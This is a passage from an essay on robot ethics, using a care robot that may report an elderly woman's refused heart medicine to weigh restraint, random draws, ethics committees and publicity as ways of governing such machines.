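CERNA also says that an operator should never be mistaken about what state a robot is in. If the phone line fails, the nurse must not take the silence to mean that Irene has swallowed her pills, so the committee adds a daily message confirming that the robot is working. Someone writes down the decision, the reasons for it, the other client's objection that no robot should report on anybody, and a review date six months later.

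The resulting rule is still incomplete. In March the doctor stops the medicine, but nobody updates the robot. Irene rightly refuses the medicine twice, and the robot reports her. No rule in the file covers this, but the nurse phones, understands within a minute what has happened, and asks the committee to add a step for changed prescriptions.

### Keeping robots out

Some robot ethicists would say that the manufacturer should never have put the robot in this position. Judging a refusal takes what they call moral competence, the ability to choose well in an ambiguous social situation with no single correct answer. A robot that looks after children or old people needs this ability, unlike a cash machine or an autopilot that lands a plane. The robots that researchers have called ethical work only in narrow settings, and calling them that may tempt people to hand over decisions for which humans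 remain responsible. It would therefore be more responsible to keep robots out of such roles than to keep trying to make them good. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, argued similarly in 2013 that robots should not decide whom to kill in war.

The advocates of restraint also reject the reply that we should build such machines and learn their limits by testing. Developers want to show what their machine can do, so they are poorly placed to look for its limits. And we can tell without a trial that leaving small children with a robot nanny for months is a bad idea.

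This position predates robots that run on language models. These models now agree with people on most written questions about hazards, but that is weak evidence that a robot would act competently in Irene's flat, so the case for caution still holds.

The main difficulty with keeping robots out of situations that demand moral competence is deciding which situations those are. Even a robot barman has to decide when a customer has had too much to drink. If that rules it out, hardly any robot could work among people, and Irene would have nobody at ten past two in the morning. Withdrawing a robot can also do harm. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, points out that some people depend on a robot for everyday activities, so ending the service is very different from uninstalling an app.

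Someone who favours restraint could have the robot keep its fall alarm and announce when the medicine is due, but ignore Irene's answer. That may well be the best design. But choosing never to report a refusal also settles the question in favour of her privacy, and somebody has to decide whether that is right for a heart medicine. People who want to keep robots out of moral situations still have to deliberate about where those situations begin.

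### Drawing lots

Grinbaum would let robots draw lots in some of these situations instead of applying a moral ranking. His example is a driverless car that cannot avoid hitting one of two people. Its developers could program a hierarchy of values, but they would have to put numbers on lives, and he thinks no such calculation would be ethically flawless, partly because people also judge an action by its later consequences, which are uncertain when the car must act. Somebody still gets hurt if the car draws lots, but the machine has not judged who deserves it, and good and evil remain human concepts.

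Grinbaum illustrates this with the biblical story of Joshua, who draws lots to find out which of his men took forbidden loot. The lot falls on Achan, who protests. In Grinbaum's telling, Joshua replies that the tribes will also divide the promised land by lot, and Achan confesses because he understands that people's trust in the procedure is at stake. Grinbaum concedes that such trust is hard to win today, as many people in France find it unfair that a random draw may decide university places.

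One objection is that choosing when to draw lots is itself a moral judgement. Somebody must decide who takes part in the draw, whether the odds are equal, and which choices the robot should make another way. Nobody would want Irene's robot to toss a coin between calling an ambulance and waiting for morning. Frédéric Serval, a data analyst at Lego who questions Grinbaum in the interview, makes a similar point about calculation when he says that a person always chooses what a program should optimise.

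Grinbaum could answer that people make these judgements beforehand and in general terms, and that the machine still does not choose between individuals. I think this answer works when the claims on both sides are equal, as when two clients fall in the same minute and there is one nurse. It doesn't work for the refused dose. If the robot tossed a coin after each refusal to decide whether to report it, the chance that nobody had heard anything after ten refusals would be 1 in 1,024. Irene would lose her privacy almost as surely as if the robot reported every refusal, and the nurse would still not hear about roughly half of the dangerous missed doses on the evening they happened.

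Grinbaum also told Orange that the draw need not be truly random, as long as users think it is. Serval asks whether users would then just have to have faith in the machine. A more practical worry is that a manufacturer could secretly favour its own customers and call the result chance. It could reassure people by publishing the method and storing the numbers behind each draw, so that investigators could repeat it. The draw would then be less opaque than Grinbaum seems to want, since he thinks human moral choices are never entirely transparent.

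### Who should deliberate

CERNA mentions a driverless car that must either hit a pedestrian or endanger its passenger. It says that scientists should help people understand this question, but that society as a whole should decide the answer. It doesn't say how society should do this.

A vote or a poll is the simplest way to deliberate about what rules leave open. In a 2012 survey that CERNA cites, Europeans rated their attitude to various robots from 0 to 10. A robot that helps them at work scored 6.1, while one that looks after their children or elderly parents scored 2.0, and only 1.5 in France. If these answers had settled the matter, Irene would have no robot. But few respondents can have encountered such a robot, and nobody could ask them what they feared. The Moral Machine survey has the same weakness, however many people take part. A committee lets people discuss their reasons, so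 the daughter can hear about the flowerpot and change her mind.

But a small group can easily leave out the people who matter most. In September 2023, 31 people met for a week at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to draft the roadmap for responsible robotics. They voted repeatedly to choose eight values: dignity, autonomy, privacy, safety, trust, fairness, accountability and sustainability. In the case of the refused dose, autonomy and privacy are reasons to stay silent and safety is a reason to report, and the list does not rank them. The participants did question their own terms. The working group on fairness, one of the four themes they had started with, came to doubt whether it deserved such a central place.

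The seminar also produced a comparison that Irene's committee could use when it decides who has control. The roboticist Michael Milford compares two systems that estimate a vehicle's position. One is right 99 per cent of the time but never detects its own failures. The other is right 95 per cent of the time but detects 95 per cent of its failures. The first is therefore wrong without warning 1 per cent of the time, and the second only 0.25 per cent. If somebody is available to take over, the less accurate system is safer, although it will ask for help in nearly 5 per cent of cases. An engineer can do this calculation, but the call centre's staff have to say whether they can answer that often.

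Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the group mainly represented researchers, most of them from the Global North, and promise to include other people in later versions. Their participant list includes universities, research institutes and two companies, but no organisation of patients or care workers.

COMETS, the ethics committee of France's national research organisation, the CNRS, had a similar range of advisers when it prepared *The phenomenon of attachment to 'social' robots* (2024). It consulted eleven people, nearly all academics or clinicians, plus two managers from robot companies. The roboticist Raja Chatila worked on the CERNA report, took part at Dagstuhl and sat on the COMETS working group. Such people know the subject extremely well, but they don't have the experience of an 81-year-old who lives alone with a robot.

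Even a well-chosen panel cannot consent on Irene's behalf. This hardly matters for the refused dose, because each client can have her own settings. It matters more for a car's speed past parked vans, because a child on the pavement cannot choose her own setting and is subject to the one other people chose.

### Whether committees change anything

Committees mostly give advice, which developers can ignore. Tessier accepts this and writes that ethics recommends but does not command. American institutional review boards are an exception because they can block experiments on people, but they review research, not products on sale.

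Advice seems to spread slowly. In 2014, CERNA asked researchers to consider whether a robot needs to resemble a living being and how that resemblance affects people. Ten years later, COMETS wrote that very few institutions, learned societies or researchers had fully taken into account the ethical issues of making robots more engaging, and it again asked them to weigh the pros and cons of a humanlike form. This is the committee's judgement rather than a count, and a committee somewhere may still have improved a particular robot.

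In one American case, advisers influenced a company's decision, though not through their advice alone. In 2022, the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced that it was developing such a drone anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Later that year, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. It took publicity to change the outcome in both cases. Human operators would have controlled the machines, and the reversals affected whether they would be built or used, not how they were designed.

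Publicity also makes it harder for a company to use a committee's approval to deflect blame. If Irene's daughter complains, the care company could point to the minutes and say that the experts approved. It would have more trouble doing so if the committee published its advice, including the other client's dissent, and the company had to explain in writing where it didn't follow that advice. Even with the committee's approval, the company would still be responsible because it decided to install the robot.

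The committee also needs to know what happened, and the robot's records may not show this. Suppose that after six months the committee has 300 log entries marked "refused" from all the company's clients, and that the robots deleted the sound recordings after three days. The members cannot tell how many entries record a real refusal and how many record someone talking to a cat. They could have asked the nurses to write one line after every call, which would have taken little effort, but they needed to think of this at the start.

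Some of the information they need is harder to get. COMETS notes that social robots might encourage patients to take their medicine regularly, but that people who grow attached to a robot may become dependent on it and judge less freely. It considers the effects too recent for clear conclusions, and recommends an observatory to collect data on many users over a long time. Irene's log cannot show whether she takes a pill because she wants it or because she doesn't want to disappoint the robot, but the nurse could ask her, preferably with the robot out of the room.
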